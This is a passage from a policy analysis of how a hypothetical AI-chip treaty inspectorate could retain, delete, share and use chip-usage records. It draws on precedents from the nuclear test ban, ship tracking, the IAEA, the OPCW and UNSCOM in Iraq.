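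The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites under a 1993 treaty, faced a more capable attacker. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russians with spying equipment at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, according to The Moscow Times. The OPCW was then identifying the substance used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England that March. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* attributes the operation to Russian military intelligence. Russia denied it.

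Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation with help from British and other Dutch agencies. The OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands, which as host country is responsible for protecting the headquarters. A chip inspectorate would also depend on its host country to protect its headquarters.

Hackers stole data from the Red Cross in 2022, and the International Criminal Court disclosed attacks on its systems in 2023 and 2025. Both bodies hold records that governments want, though neither is an inspectorate.

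A deletion rule with proper wiping would have protected the IAEA's old server, but not the OPCW, whose attackers probably wanted material from a live investigation. An inspectorate has to keep disputed records for as long as the dispute lasts, which is also when a government has most reason to steal them. It should store these records separately from other records, under different keys and with no connection to the outside.

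### How long to keep each kind of record

Baker and colleagues suggest that the storage period for sensitive data could be very short, "perhaps days", if checks find nothing wrong. Such a short period makes sense for training data and users' questions, which are highly revealing. But it would be too short for hourly chip records, because suspicions often arise late.

Suppose a developer secretly trains a banned model for three months and releases it six months after training ends, and its abilities make other governments suspicious. The earliest records of the training are then nine months old.

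| Retention period | Records of the run left on release day | Time before the earliest ones expire |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | None | None |
| 90 days | None | None |
| 1 year | All | 3 months |
| 2 years | All | 15 months |
| 5 years | All | 4 years and 3 months |

Two years would be a reasonable minimum for the host to keep its copy, because NVIDIA's default of one year would give inspectors little time for an investigation. Keeping the data for five years would help inspectors investigate a model that a government never released, but it would also create a more detailed history that somebody could steal.

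The inspectorate needs the detail for a shorter time. With 90 days of records, it could investigate a sudden silence and compare the chips' reports with the next quarterly register under the MIRI draft. One possible set of periods is:

| Kind of record | Inspectorate | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Detail for 90 days, daily totals for five years | Detail for two years |
| Flagged as suspicious | Detail until inspectors close the inquiry, with a review every 90 days | Detail until inspectors close the inquiry, and for at least two years |
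| Disputed between parties | Sealed copy until a year after the final ruling | The same |
| Commitments | For the life of the treaty | The same |

Commitments can be kept permanently because they are tiny and reveal almost nothing. If the 10 million chips were in 500 clusters, and each cluster produced one 32-byte root a day, a year of roots would take up less than six megabytes. After the host deletes the records, the roots are useless unless somebody kept a copy of those records. A whistleblower who had saved the right files could use the root to prove the files were genuine. Some governments may therefore be reluctant to accept permanent commitments.

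The inspectorate could get around the limits and keep everything by flagging every record. The 90-day review would help prevent this if inspectors had to justify each extension to someone outside the inspectorate. A flag could also warn a guilty host that it was under suspicion. The inspectorate could hide the real flags by ordering hosts to preserve a random selection of other records.

Random selection could also reduce what hosts have to store. The 20,000-chip cluster would need about 35 hours to break the MIRI draft's limit and would produce 700,000 hourly records in that time. If the host kept only 1%, about 7,000 would remain, plenty to show that the cluster had been busy. But a 1% sample would be of little use for tracing a single smuggled chip.

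Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose the sample from the fingerprints, without seeing the data. An owner who made the choice could cheat. For example, if the rule were to keep every record whose fingerprint fell in a certain range, the owner could make tiny changes to a record it wanted to hide until its fingerprint fell outside the range.

### Deletion that others can check

An inspectorate can show that it has wiped a disk, but it can't show that the disk held the only copy. Checking that a host still has its records is much easier. As with altered chips, a random sample of 300 records would give inspectors a 95% chance of noticing if the host had lost 1% of its records.

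The best way to make deletion checkable is to destroy keys instead of files. The inspectorate could encrypt each month's records with a separate key and split that key among the five holders who share the certificate key, so that any three could open the records. When the records were due for deletion, each holder would destroy its share in front of witnesses. Once any three had done so, the other two could not recover the key, even if they had secretly kept their shares.

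Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those on backups and forgotten machines, whereas wiping one disk leaves any copies on other disks intact. If the IAEA had encrypted its old server and destroyed the key, the thieves would have obtained unreadable files.

Three dishonest holders could still keep copies of their shares and open the records later. Anyone who had read a record before the deadline could also have copied it. To limit such copying, the inspectorate could open records only on machines that cannot export files, and log every reading. A thief who already had the encrypted files might also be able to read them decades after the holders destroyed the key, if somebody broke the encryption.

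### When a party withdraws

A government that leaves the treaty will probably want its data destroyed. If the inspectorate had to destroy the data at once, a government could train a banned model, withdraw and have the evidence erased. But cautious governments might refuse to join if the inspectorate could keep everything forever.

The simplest compromise is to keep the ordinary deletion dates. The inspectorate would delete the last detailed routine records 90 days after the withdrawal took effect and the last daily totals five years after it. It would keep flagged and disputed records until it had settled those cases, and it would keep the commitments.

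The larger problem is the two years of detailed records that the departing government holds itself, because it has no duty to show them to inspectors once it has left. Inspectors should therefore make their final challenges during the notice period, which is three months under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. With 3,200 random records from each cluster, they could check the whole two years before losing access. A government that refused these challenges would leave with an unresolved violation on its record.

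If the departing government holds a share of the keys, the other holders should replace all the shares before it leaves, so that its old share no longer works with theirs. A government that has spent five years receiving data about its rivals' chips will still keep what it learned, and the only protection against that is to have given it less detail from the beginning.

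## Which treaty parties may see the data?

Every party should see how many chips each country has and how much computing those chips do in total. Only the inspectorate's staff should routinely see the detailed records, but a party to a formal dispute should see the records the dispute is about. Some existing systems are more open than this, and others are less open. The nuclear test ban gives every member all the data, and ship tracking gives each government the reports that concern it. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates show other governments only part of what their staff know.

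### Full access under the nuclear test ban

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that measure ground tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Article IV of the treaty requires the centre to give all parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data" (CTBTO, 2023).

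A government can have readings forwarded automatically or search the archive itself. The centre also sends lists of detected signals, and bulletins that screen out events that look natural, such as earthquakes. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the member states, so a government that distrusts the centre's analysis can analyse the raw data itself.

According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the centre forwards continuous readings in real time and sends out about 14 terabytes of data and analysis a year. Members fund the system through contributions based on the United Nations scale, under which rich countries pay most. The 2025 budget was $139 million. Members get the standard products free and pay only for extras. A member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote under a clause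 that does not cut off its access to data.

A member worried by the data can question another member directly, and that member must answer within 48 hours. It can also send the question through the 51-member Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward it and another 24 to pass on the reply, so the exchange takes at most four days. The council tells all other members about the question and the answer. The only exception to the duty to share data is confidential information about civil and military activities that inspectors come across in their work.

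By August 2025, 187 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 178 had ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* reports that nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's data centre already serves the signatories on a provisional basis, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

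### Russian stations stop transmitting

In August 2019 the test-ban organisation's members had equal access to its data, but the data had a gap. On 8 August an explosion at a military test site near Severodvinsk, in northern Russia, killed at least five nuclear engineers. Russian officials said it had happened during a rocket test involving "isotope power sources", and outsiders suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days later the organisation said that four of its stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion, according to The Barents Observer's *Russia’s Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion*.

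The same day, the two Russian radiation stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. The Fiji Times reported that Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on 13 August. Lassina Zerbo, who then led the test-ban organisation, published a simulation of the path any radioactive plume would have taken. In the simulation, the plume reached Dubna on 10 August, Kirov on the 11th and Zalesovo on the 13th. Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, was outside the simulation's map.

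Russia had seven such stations, according to Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019). Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna, told DW that the loss of four or five could indicate that somebody had deliberately switched off those in the path of air from Severodvinsk. Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) raised the question of whether the failures were due to chance. The network's particle stations delivered about 95.5% of their data in 2024. If each Russian station had independently been down 4.5% of the time, the chance of at least four out of seven being down at any given moment would have been about one in 8,000.

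A fault in a shared communications link would make that figure meaningless, and Russia claimed roughly that kind of fault. But the stations stopped in two pairs, three days apart, and three of the four stopped at about the time the simulated plume would have reached them. A deliberate shutdown is the more likely explanation, although the Bilibino station fits it poorly.

Russia could stop sending data because the host country owns and operates each station. The Kremlin said there was nothing to worry about, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019). The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary. By 20 August at least one station was transmitting again, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

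"All data are available to our Member States," Zerbo wrote, in a message reproduced by The Moscow Times (2019). Any member could see the signals from the explosion, the Russian readings until they stopped, the gap that followed and the readings from stations elsewhere, but none could see what was in the air over Dubna after the station there stopped transmitting. Foreign stations were a poor substitute because, in the model DW described, the plume travelled almost entirely over Russian territory. Some of the best clues came from outside the network. A running log by the University of Vienna (2019) recorded on 26 August that fission isotopes had been detected, which pointed to a reactor accident.

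Equal access meant that Zerbo could not have hidden the silence as a favour to Russia, since every government with an account could see which stations had stopped transmitting. But the explosion was not a nuclear test, so Russia had not broken the test ban. It probably wanted to hide the details of a weapon. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought so too, and said that this was "not a legitimate reason" to stop transmitting. A government might likewise cut off chip reports to hide a lawful military project, and other parties would find it hard to tell this from cheating.

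### Access by role in ship tracking

The Long-Range Identification and Tracking system (LRIT) covers passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage and mobile drilling rigs on international voyages. Each ship automatically reports its identity, its position and the time. The rules are in regulation V/19-1 of the main treaty on safety at sea, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, added through IMO's *Resolution MSC.202(81)* (2006). A government's rights depend on its connection with the ship:

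- The flag state, where the ship is registered, can follow it anywhere.
- A port state can follow a ship that has said it is coming to one of its ports, unless the ship is in another country's internal waters.
- A coastal state can follow any ship within 1,000 nautical miles (1,852 km) of its coast, unless the ship is in its own flag state's territorial sea.

Governments disagreed about that last distance. Slides hosted by the Nippon Foundation show that in 2005 the United States wanted 2,000 nautical miles, Australia 1,000 and the European Commission 400, while Iran, China and Brazil wanted 200. Negotiators nearly dropped the coastal right.

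Each ship reports every six hours to a data centre that its flag state has chosen. IMO's *Resolution MSC.263(84)/Rev.1* (2022) requires the report to reach an entitled government within 15 minutes. That government can also ask for an extra report, which should arrive within 30 minutes, or for reports as often as every 15 minutes. The data centres keep the reports for at least a year and pass them to each other through an international exchange. The exchange cannot read or store a ship's position, and it logs only message headers so that an auditor can check each year that governments received only what they had asked for and were entitled to.

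The government that asks for a report pays for it, but rescue services get reports free. Governments must respect commercial confidentiality and protect the data from disclosure. If one breaks the rules, others may report it to the IMO, but the regulation sets no penalty. A flag state can also decide at any time to stop coastal states from following its ships, "to meet security or other concerns". It must tell the IMO, which tells the other governments. A chip treaty could include the same duty to give notice. Such a duty would have removed any doubt about whether Russia's silence in 2019 was deliberate.

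Few governments use their coastal rights. The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), which audits the system, found in *Operational impact of maximum LRIT periodic information exchange* (2026) that most governments receive reports only from ships under their own flag. The exchange handled 13.5 million routine reports to coastal states in 2025. It would have handled about 214 million if all 124 entitled governments had requested everything, so they received roughly 6% of the reports available to them.

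According to IMSO's *Circular Letter No. 57* (2026), the exchange could handle the full volume, and the extra storage would cost about $50 a year per terabyte. Technical capacity is therefore not the obstacle. The fees probably discourage some governments, though others may be content with the public signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions. In May 2026 the IMO's safety committee approved draft rules to give coastal states the reports free, according to Bureau Veritas' *NCSR 13 Summary Report* (2026), but the change would not take effect until 2032.

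The data is also incomplete. IMSO found that only 64% of the expected reports arrived, and that about 36% of ships had a gap of at least a day in any 30-day period. The causes included permitted pauses, faulty equipment and rule violations. At that rate, a chip inspectorate would have far too many gaps to investigate.

Access to chip data would be very uneven if a treaty based it on each country's role, giving rights to the country where a chip is installed, the country whose company owns it and the country that exported it. If an American cloud company bought a chip from NVIDIA, installed it in Kuala Lumpur and rented it to a Chinese customer, Malaysia would have one claim to the chip's data, as host. The United States would have two, as the owner's country and the exporter, and China would have none. Because NVIDIA designs most of the world's AI chips, the exporter's right alone would let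 the United States follow most of them. China would be very unlikely to accept that without an equivalent right.

### Restricted access at the IAEA and OPCW

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, shares much less information. Paragraph 5 of its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons forbids it to pass what it learns to any other state. Staff may see the information only if they need it for their work. The agency may give its 35-member Board of Governors specific details, but only those the board needs to do its job. It may publish summaries only if the board and the states concerned agree.

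Other governments therefore mostly learn the agency's conclusions, usually once a year, with extra reports on difficult cases such as Iran. All members contribute to the cost, including those that see very little of the evidence. If an employee leaks information, the agency follows procedures its board has approved and can discipline the employee. The inspected government can take a dispute about the agreement, including its confidentiality clause, to an arbitral tribunal.

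These rules have worked better for raw data than for reports. Journalists have repeatedly obtained the agency's confidential reports on Iran soon after governments received them. A chip inspectorate should assume that anything it sends to dozens of governments will reach the press, and leave out anything that would do serious harm if published.

The Confidentiality Annex to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, to routinely give parties the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including each other's initial and annual declarations. The declaring state decides how sensitive its information is, using the OPCW's three grades of classification, the strictest of which is "highly protected". OPCW staff see the detailed findings of inspections, while other parties usually get general reports. Annual declarations of past activities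 are due within 90 days of the end of the year, so the data parties receive is often months old.

Parties share the general costs according to the UN scale of assessments, but a state that declares chemical weapons normally pays for the checks on its own stockpile. The annex also has the most detailed rules on leaks. The director-general must investigate a plausible allegation, can punish staff and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity. A special commission hears disputes between a government and the organisation. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its employees, so a company whose trade secret was leaked might be able to sue only the employee.

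Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspects another of cheating can ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own. A party can also demand a challenge inspection, and the final report then goes to every party. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No party has demanded one since the convention took effect in 1997. The right may have deterred some cheating, but the lack of requests suggests that governments are reluctant to make an accusation they might fail to prove.

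### Equal rights and unequal ability

To use the data it has a legal right to under the test ban, a government needs an account, a reliable connection, software and people who can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. Many governments assign this work to a national data centre, which may be a large institute with its own sensors or a few people at a university. Jamaica's, for instance, is the earthquake unit of the University of the West Indies.

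The strongest centres also build the tools that others use. The Vienna data centre bases part of its new system on software donated by the United States, and the American national centre supplied the latest version of the screen analysts use. Experts from 25 national centres were testing it in 2025. Norway's centre contributed another tool, and France's helped to develop a third. These contributions help other members, but they also show how much of the expertise is in a few countries.

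The test-ban organisation has tried to narrow the gap. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, which began in 2022, helps governments set up accounts and national centres. It also installs computer equipment in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. In 2024, staff from 12 countries, including Bolivia, Ethiopia and Yemen, took a course in Vienna on analysing the network's data. An advanced course on radioactive particles that year also drew people from 12 countries. The organisation often gives its training in the participants' own languages (CTBTO, 2026).

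The organisation also gives governments free analysis software, which can combine the network's data with readings from local stations. If a government still cannot identify an event, the Vienna centre will help analyse the data at no charge, within reason. This help is probably more useful to a small country than the raw data, but it comes from the same institution that the country might want to check.

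A group of small states could also set up a joint centre for chip data, with perhaps ten analysts between them instead of one each. In ship tracking, 32 European states used one joint data centre in 2020, according to EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency.

Some checks on chip data would be much easier than seismology. A government with an ordinary laptop could verify a signature, add up operation counts or notice that a daily fingerprint was missing. Judging whether activity came from training a new model or from answering users' questions would be harder. The people best able to judge this are employed by a handful of AI companies, most of them in the United States and China. Equal access would let every party check whether the records were complete, but the United States and China, which have the most to hide, would still be the best at interpreting them.

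### The case for showing everyone everything

The best argument for equal access is that it would let small states check the inspectorate. If a director ignored a 72-hour gap in reporting as a favour to a powerful member, any government with the records could point it out. Small states would also have less reason to suspect that the great powers had written the conclusions in advance. The MIRI draft treaty guarantees the United States and China all the information its inspectorate holds. If other parties got less, they would have to trust those two governments about a great deal.

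A small state with no large clusters also has an interest in the outcome, because it could suffer as much as any other if somebody broke a limit on dangerous AI development, and it would pay its share of the inspectorate's budget.

The test ban is a misleading precedent for full access. Almost all the events its seismometers record are natural, and a list of earthquakes in Nevada reveals little about American business or defence. Chip data, however, would mostly describe the owners' lawful work, and full access would give each government a continuously updated list of its rivals' most valuable computing sites. A cluster of 20,000 chips at $30,000 each would be a $600 million target for sabotage, not counting the models stored there.

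Giving more governments access would also make a leak more likely. If 100 governments held the records and each had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 63%, and no confidentiality rule could make the leaked records secret again.

The great powers can already find the largest clusters by satellite, and supporters of equal access could cite this in its favor. But satellites reveal much less about when a training run began or how many chips it used. The list would also give new information to governments without good satellites, and to any criminals who obtained it from them.

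The danger outweighs the benefit, because small states can check the inspectorate without each holding a copy of the records. They most need proof that it has not hidden a gap in reporting or changed a record, and the daily fingerprints and a list of alarms would provide most of that proof.

### A tiered rule

A treaty could divide access as follows.

| Information | Who sees it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
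| Total chips and operations for each country | Every party | Every three months |
| Daily fingerprints of the stored records | Every party | The next day |
| Alarms and unexplained silences, with code numbers instead of site names | Every party | Within a day |
| Detailed records | Inspectorate staff who need them, and the host government for its own chips | Hourly |
| One cluster's detailed records for a set period | The parties to a formal dispute and an expert panel | After the dispute procedure below |

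Totals can still reveal secrets. If Malaysia had only one large cluster, its national total would be the usage figure of the company operating that cluster. The inspectorate could combine countries with fewer than, say, five clusters into regional totals. It should also publish the totals every three months rather than daily, since anyone comparing one day's figure with the next could see a new cluster start up.

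The list of alarms lets a small state start a dispute without seeing the raw data. The list might show, for example, that cluster 217 in China had sent no data for 72 hours and that the inspectorate had accepted the owner's explanation. The state could then ask why the inspectorate accepted it.

A dishonest director could leave an alarm off the list. To guard against this, the treaty could have the parties choose five auditors by lot each year from countries with few chips. The auditors could read any record inside the inspectorate's building, on machines that cannot export files, and would report missing alarms to all the parties. Their role on behalf of the other members would be roughly that of the EU's overseer at the US Treasury. Five supervised auditors would be far easier to protect than 100 governments with their own copies of the data, although a great power would certainly try to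 recruit or threaten the auditors.

The inspectorate should pay for all of this from its general budget. Ship tracking suggests that governments may not use a right if they have to pay each time, and small states would probably be the first to give it up. The treaty should also copy the OPCW's rules on leaks, but make the inspectorate itself liable for its employees.

### The United States demands China's records

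The rule would be tested hardest if one great power demanded the other's data. Suppose the United States claims in May that a 20,000-chip cluster in Guizhou, China, trained a banned model in March, and asks for all of the cluster's hourly records from March, about 15 million. The result would depend on the treaty's access model.

| Model | What the United States would get | How China could prevent it |
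|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Nothing new, because it would already have the records | By cutting off the reports in March |
| Ship tracking | The records, if it had a role such as exporter of the chips | By announcing that it would no longer share them |
| IAEA | The staff's conclusions, in a report to the board | It would not need to, because the records would stay with the staff |
| OPCW | China's declarations, and an inspection report if it demanded one | By persuading three-quarters of the council to stop the inspection |
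| Tiered rule | An answer first, and the records only if that failed to settle the matter | By persuading three-quarters of the council, or by ending its cooperation |

Under the tiered rule, the dispute could proceed like this:

1. **Request.** The United States names the cluster, the month and its reasons. The inspectorate immediately stops deleting the records from March, which it would otherwise start to do at the end of May.
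2. **Explanation.** China has 48 hours to reply, as under the test ban.
3. **Staff answer.** The inspectorate adds up the cluster's operations for March and tells both governments whether the total, and the pattern of work behind it, is consistent with China's explanation.
4. **Panel.** If the United States is not satisfied, experts from countries that both sides accept examine the detailed records and report to all the parties.
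5. **Release.** If the panel cannot clear China, American and Chinese experts examine the cluster's records for March together in the inspectorate's building. Release goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours.

Most disputes would probably end at the third or fourth step, before either rival had seen the other's records. China could ask for extra protection for a military cluster, such as having the panel remove details irrelevant to the treaty. Because the inspectorate already holds the records for the past 90 days, China could not withhold them as Iran withheld its recordings. But if the United States waited until November, only China would have the detailed records, and the procedure would depend on China's cooperation or on a penalty for refusing.

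This procedure is too slow for a training run in progress. The test ban's exchange of questions can take four days, enough time for the Guizhou cluster to perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly three times the limit in the MIRI draft. The inspectorate's staff would need to be able to demand electricity readings or visit the site while the governments were exchanging letters.

The reversed vote makes it harder for a country to block the release of its data. If release needed the council's approval, China could lobby friendly members to abstain. Under the OPCW's method, it would have to persuade three-quarters of the members to vote openly against examining the evidence, which even a great power would find difficult. The United States might object to this rule if China demanded the records of a cluster in Texas, and either government might refuse to join a treaty that denied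 it a veto over its own data.

A government could also use disputes to spy. If China had 150 clusters and the United States challenged a different one every week, the United States could challenge them all in under three years. A limit of perhaps five demands a year against any one country would prevent this. The panel could also reject demands that gave no specific reason, and a party that lost several disputes in a row could forfeit its next one. These limits should apply equally to all parties, because a small state may also have a good reason to make a demand.

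The rule would not force China to keep sending reports after losing the vote. It could cut off every cluster in the country and blame network problems, as Russia did with its radiation stations. The other parties would at least know when the reports stopped, how many clusters were cut off, and what question China had been facing at the time. A treaty should also suspend the rights of any party that stops reporting, so China would lose access to American data. That loss would matter to a government worried about American AI development, but much less to one that had already decided to leave the treaty.

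## Would the inspectorate's own data reduce its reliance on great-power intelligence?

The inspectorate's own data would reduce its reliance on great-power intelligence, but mainly for registered chips. It could use its records to check accusations about registered clusters and decide which ones to visit, without asking Washington or Beijing for help. It would still need satellites, informants and trade records to find unregistered chips, which a government that planned to cheat would probably use.

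An inspectorate relies on a government's intelligence when it could not do a job properly without that intelligence. The table lists four jobs that the UN's inspectors had to do in Iraq and what chip data could contribute to each.

| Task | What inspectors in Iraq used | What chip data would add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown sites | Defectors, satellite photographs, suppliers' records | Almost nothing |
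| Choosing where to inspect | Governments' tips, aerial photographs | A daily list of registered clusters that have gone silent |
| Checking a tip | Visits, samples, interviews, documents | Signed records, if the tip concerns registered chips |
| Persuading other states | Reports to the Security Council | Evidence that other governments can verify |

### What governments gave UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and the council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest.

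UNSCOM started with no formal budget. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the agency that later replaced it, says that national governments chose and paid almost all its staff. They also lent it vehicles and helicopters. The United States provided U-2 spy plane flights for free, and governments supplied already-interpreted satellite pictures.

A member state even supplied the encryption for UNSCOM's messages. The inspectors wanted to keep their plans from Iraq, and accepted that the countries with the best codebreakers might be able to read the messages. A chip inspectorate could not accept that risk, because it would be inspecting those same countries.

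Governments also told the inspectors where to look. UNSCOM (1999) listed information from member states among the five main forms of its work. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA inspector recalled that the American, British, French and German governments freely gave "excellent intelligence on where to look".

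With this help, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of a large number of chemical weapons and got Iraq to admit in 1995 to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for four years.

### The spying disclosures

On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the newspapers said the information had helped Washington choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

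UNSCOM had its own reason to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, because the same units guarded the country's leader and its illicit weapons. According to TIME, Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. It passed the intercepted material relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. American officials called this intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

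Ritter told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping and was "not feeding any of it back". Butler denied having let the Americans take charge.

The Washington Post reported a more serious abuse on 2 March. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad through equipment that American technicians had installed in 1996. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate. The White House would not comment directly. Butler, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general all denied knowledge of the operation.

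The hidden antennas are the most relevant warning for a chip inspectorate. A government that supplied the inspectorate's landmark servers, or the machines that relay chip reports, would have a similar opportunity to spy. Checking the reports' signatures would not expose the spying, because the reports would be genuine.

The inspections had already ended before the disclosures. Iraq banned them in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring that October, and the inspectors left in December, just before the air strikes. But the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, because Iraq had long accused the inspectors of gathering intelligence for its enemies and could now cite American newspapers. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that officials and diplomats said the inspection system was less likely to survive.

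In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new agency, UNMOVIC. Its head, Hans Blix, told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war (Iraq Inquiry, 2010) that one reason for the change was that "the whole of UNSCOM was discredited" by the scandal. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, mainly because Iraq would not admit them.

UNMOVIC hired most of its staff on UN contracts and bought its own satellite images. Governments could give it intelligence through a single office, but its policy was to give them none in return. UNMOVIC conceded that this policy may have discouraged some governments from sharing. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that in practice the inspectors probably did tell a government whether its tip had led to anything.

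The MIRI draft treaty would drop the one-way rule by requiring its inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it received. The two governments would then not need to collect that information covertly, with hidden antennas for example. But a third country, such as Malaysia, could repeat Iraq's complaint that inspectors were collecting intelligence for a great power, and cite the treaty as proof.

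### The forged documents from Niger

The IAEA had more success in Iraq when it could compare a government's tip with independent evidence. In 2001 and 2002 a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italian, told the United States that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. On 19 December 2002 the US State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding its efforts to buy the uranium.

The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence but did not get it until 4 February 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. During the 47-day wait, President George W. Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When American officials handed over the material, they said they could not confirm the reports.

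The IAEA took 27 days to reach a conclusion. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal. Iraq described a 1999 visit to Niger by one of its officials that might have started the story. The IAEA then compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government.

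The forgeries were crude. Sources told CNN (2003) that the president's signature on one letter looked "childlike" and that another, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a man who had last been foreign minister 14 years earlier. On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". Four days later, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (CIA, 2003) said that the agency did not dispute this.

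France told the United States in November 2002 that it also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and that it believed the information. The French information turned out to be based on the same forgeries. An inspectorate that judged the claim by counting the governments that supported it would have become more confident for no good reason.

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says the forgery did not show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. The test that exposed the forgery depended on access to Niger's official letters, and a more skilful forgery might have passed it.

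Exposing the forgery did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said the IAEA was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme, and the invasion began three days later.

### Tips about registered chips

A chip inspectorate would already have authentic records to check suspect ones against, the equivalent of Niger's genuine letters. If a government handed over what it said were stolen logs from a registered cluster in Guizhou, China, showing a banned training run in March, the inspectorate could check whether the chips' device keys had signed the logs and whether they matched the fingerprint the host had sent at the time. This might take an afternoon instead of 27 days, and the inspectorate would not need to know who had stolen the logs.

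Chip data could also help inspectors check some tips about secret sites. Suppose an informant photographs serial numbers in an undeclared data centre, and the register shows that chips with those numbers reported from Kuala Lumpur the same day. The photograph may be fake, or somebody may have copied the labels. Somebody may also have extracted the chips' keys and be using them to send false reports, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem with location reporting. Inspectors could look for the chips in Kuala Lumpur.

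If the Guizhou records showed no violation, they would clear only the Guizhou cluster. The developer might have trained the model somewhere else, on chips that sent no reports.

### 9,500 silent chips

The inspectorate could also use chip data to choose where to inspect, but it could not treat every missing report as suspicious. Suppose 950,000 AI chips are enrolled and 1% of them are offline on any given day, so that 9,500 fail to report. UNMOVIC averaged just over six inspections a day in Iraq, so an inspectorate of similar size could visit almost none of those chips.

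The inspectorate would do better to look at whole clusters. A cluster of 20,000 chips would have 200 silent chips on an average day, but the number would vary, and it would vary more if chips failed in groups. If chips fail in groups of *g*, the standard deviation, which measures the typical variation, is

√(20,000 × *g* × 0.01 × 0.99).

| Chips that fail together | Typical variation around 200 | Would 300 silent chips be unusual? |
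|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | Extremely |
| 8, in one server | 40 | Somewhat |
| 72, in one rack | 119 | No |

An inspectorate that ignored shared power supplies and network switches would therefore raise many false alarms. The earlier threshold of 5% of the cluster, or 1,000 chips, would be safer. If chips failed by the rack, about 14 racks would have to be down at once to reach it, when fewer than three would be normal.

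Counting only chips that had been silent for several days would narrow the list further. If half the silent chips came back each day, about 1,200 of the 9,500 would have been silent for at least three days, 74 for at least a week and probably none for two weeks. In practice some chips would have broken permanently, so the two-week list would consist mostly of broken chips and chips somebody had taken away.

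One possible set of rules is:

| What is silent | For how long | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A few chips or one rack | Less than 14 days | The owner records the fault |
| The same chips | 14 days or more | The owner shows the chips to inspectors |
| At least 5% of a cluster | 12 hours | The inspectorate demands electricity readings and the chips' running totals |
| At least 5% of a cluster, with readings missing or inconsistent | 24 hours | Inspectors visit |

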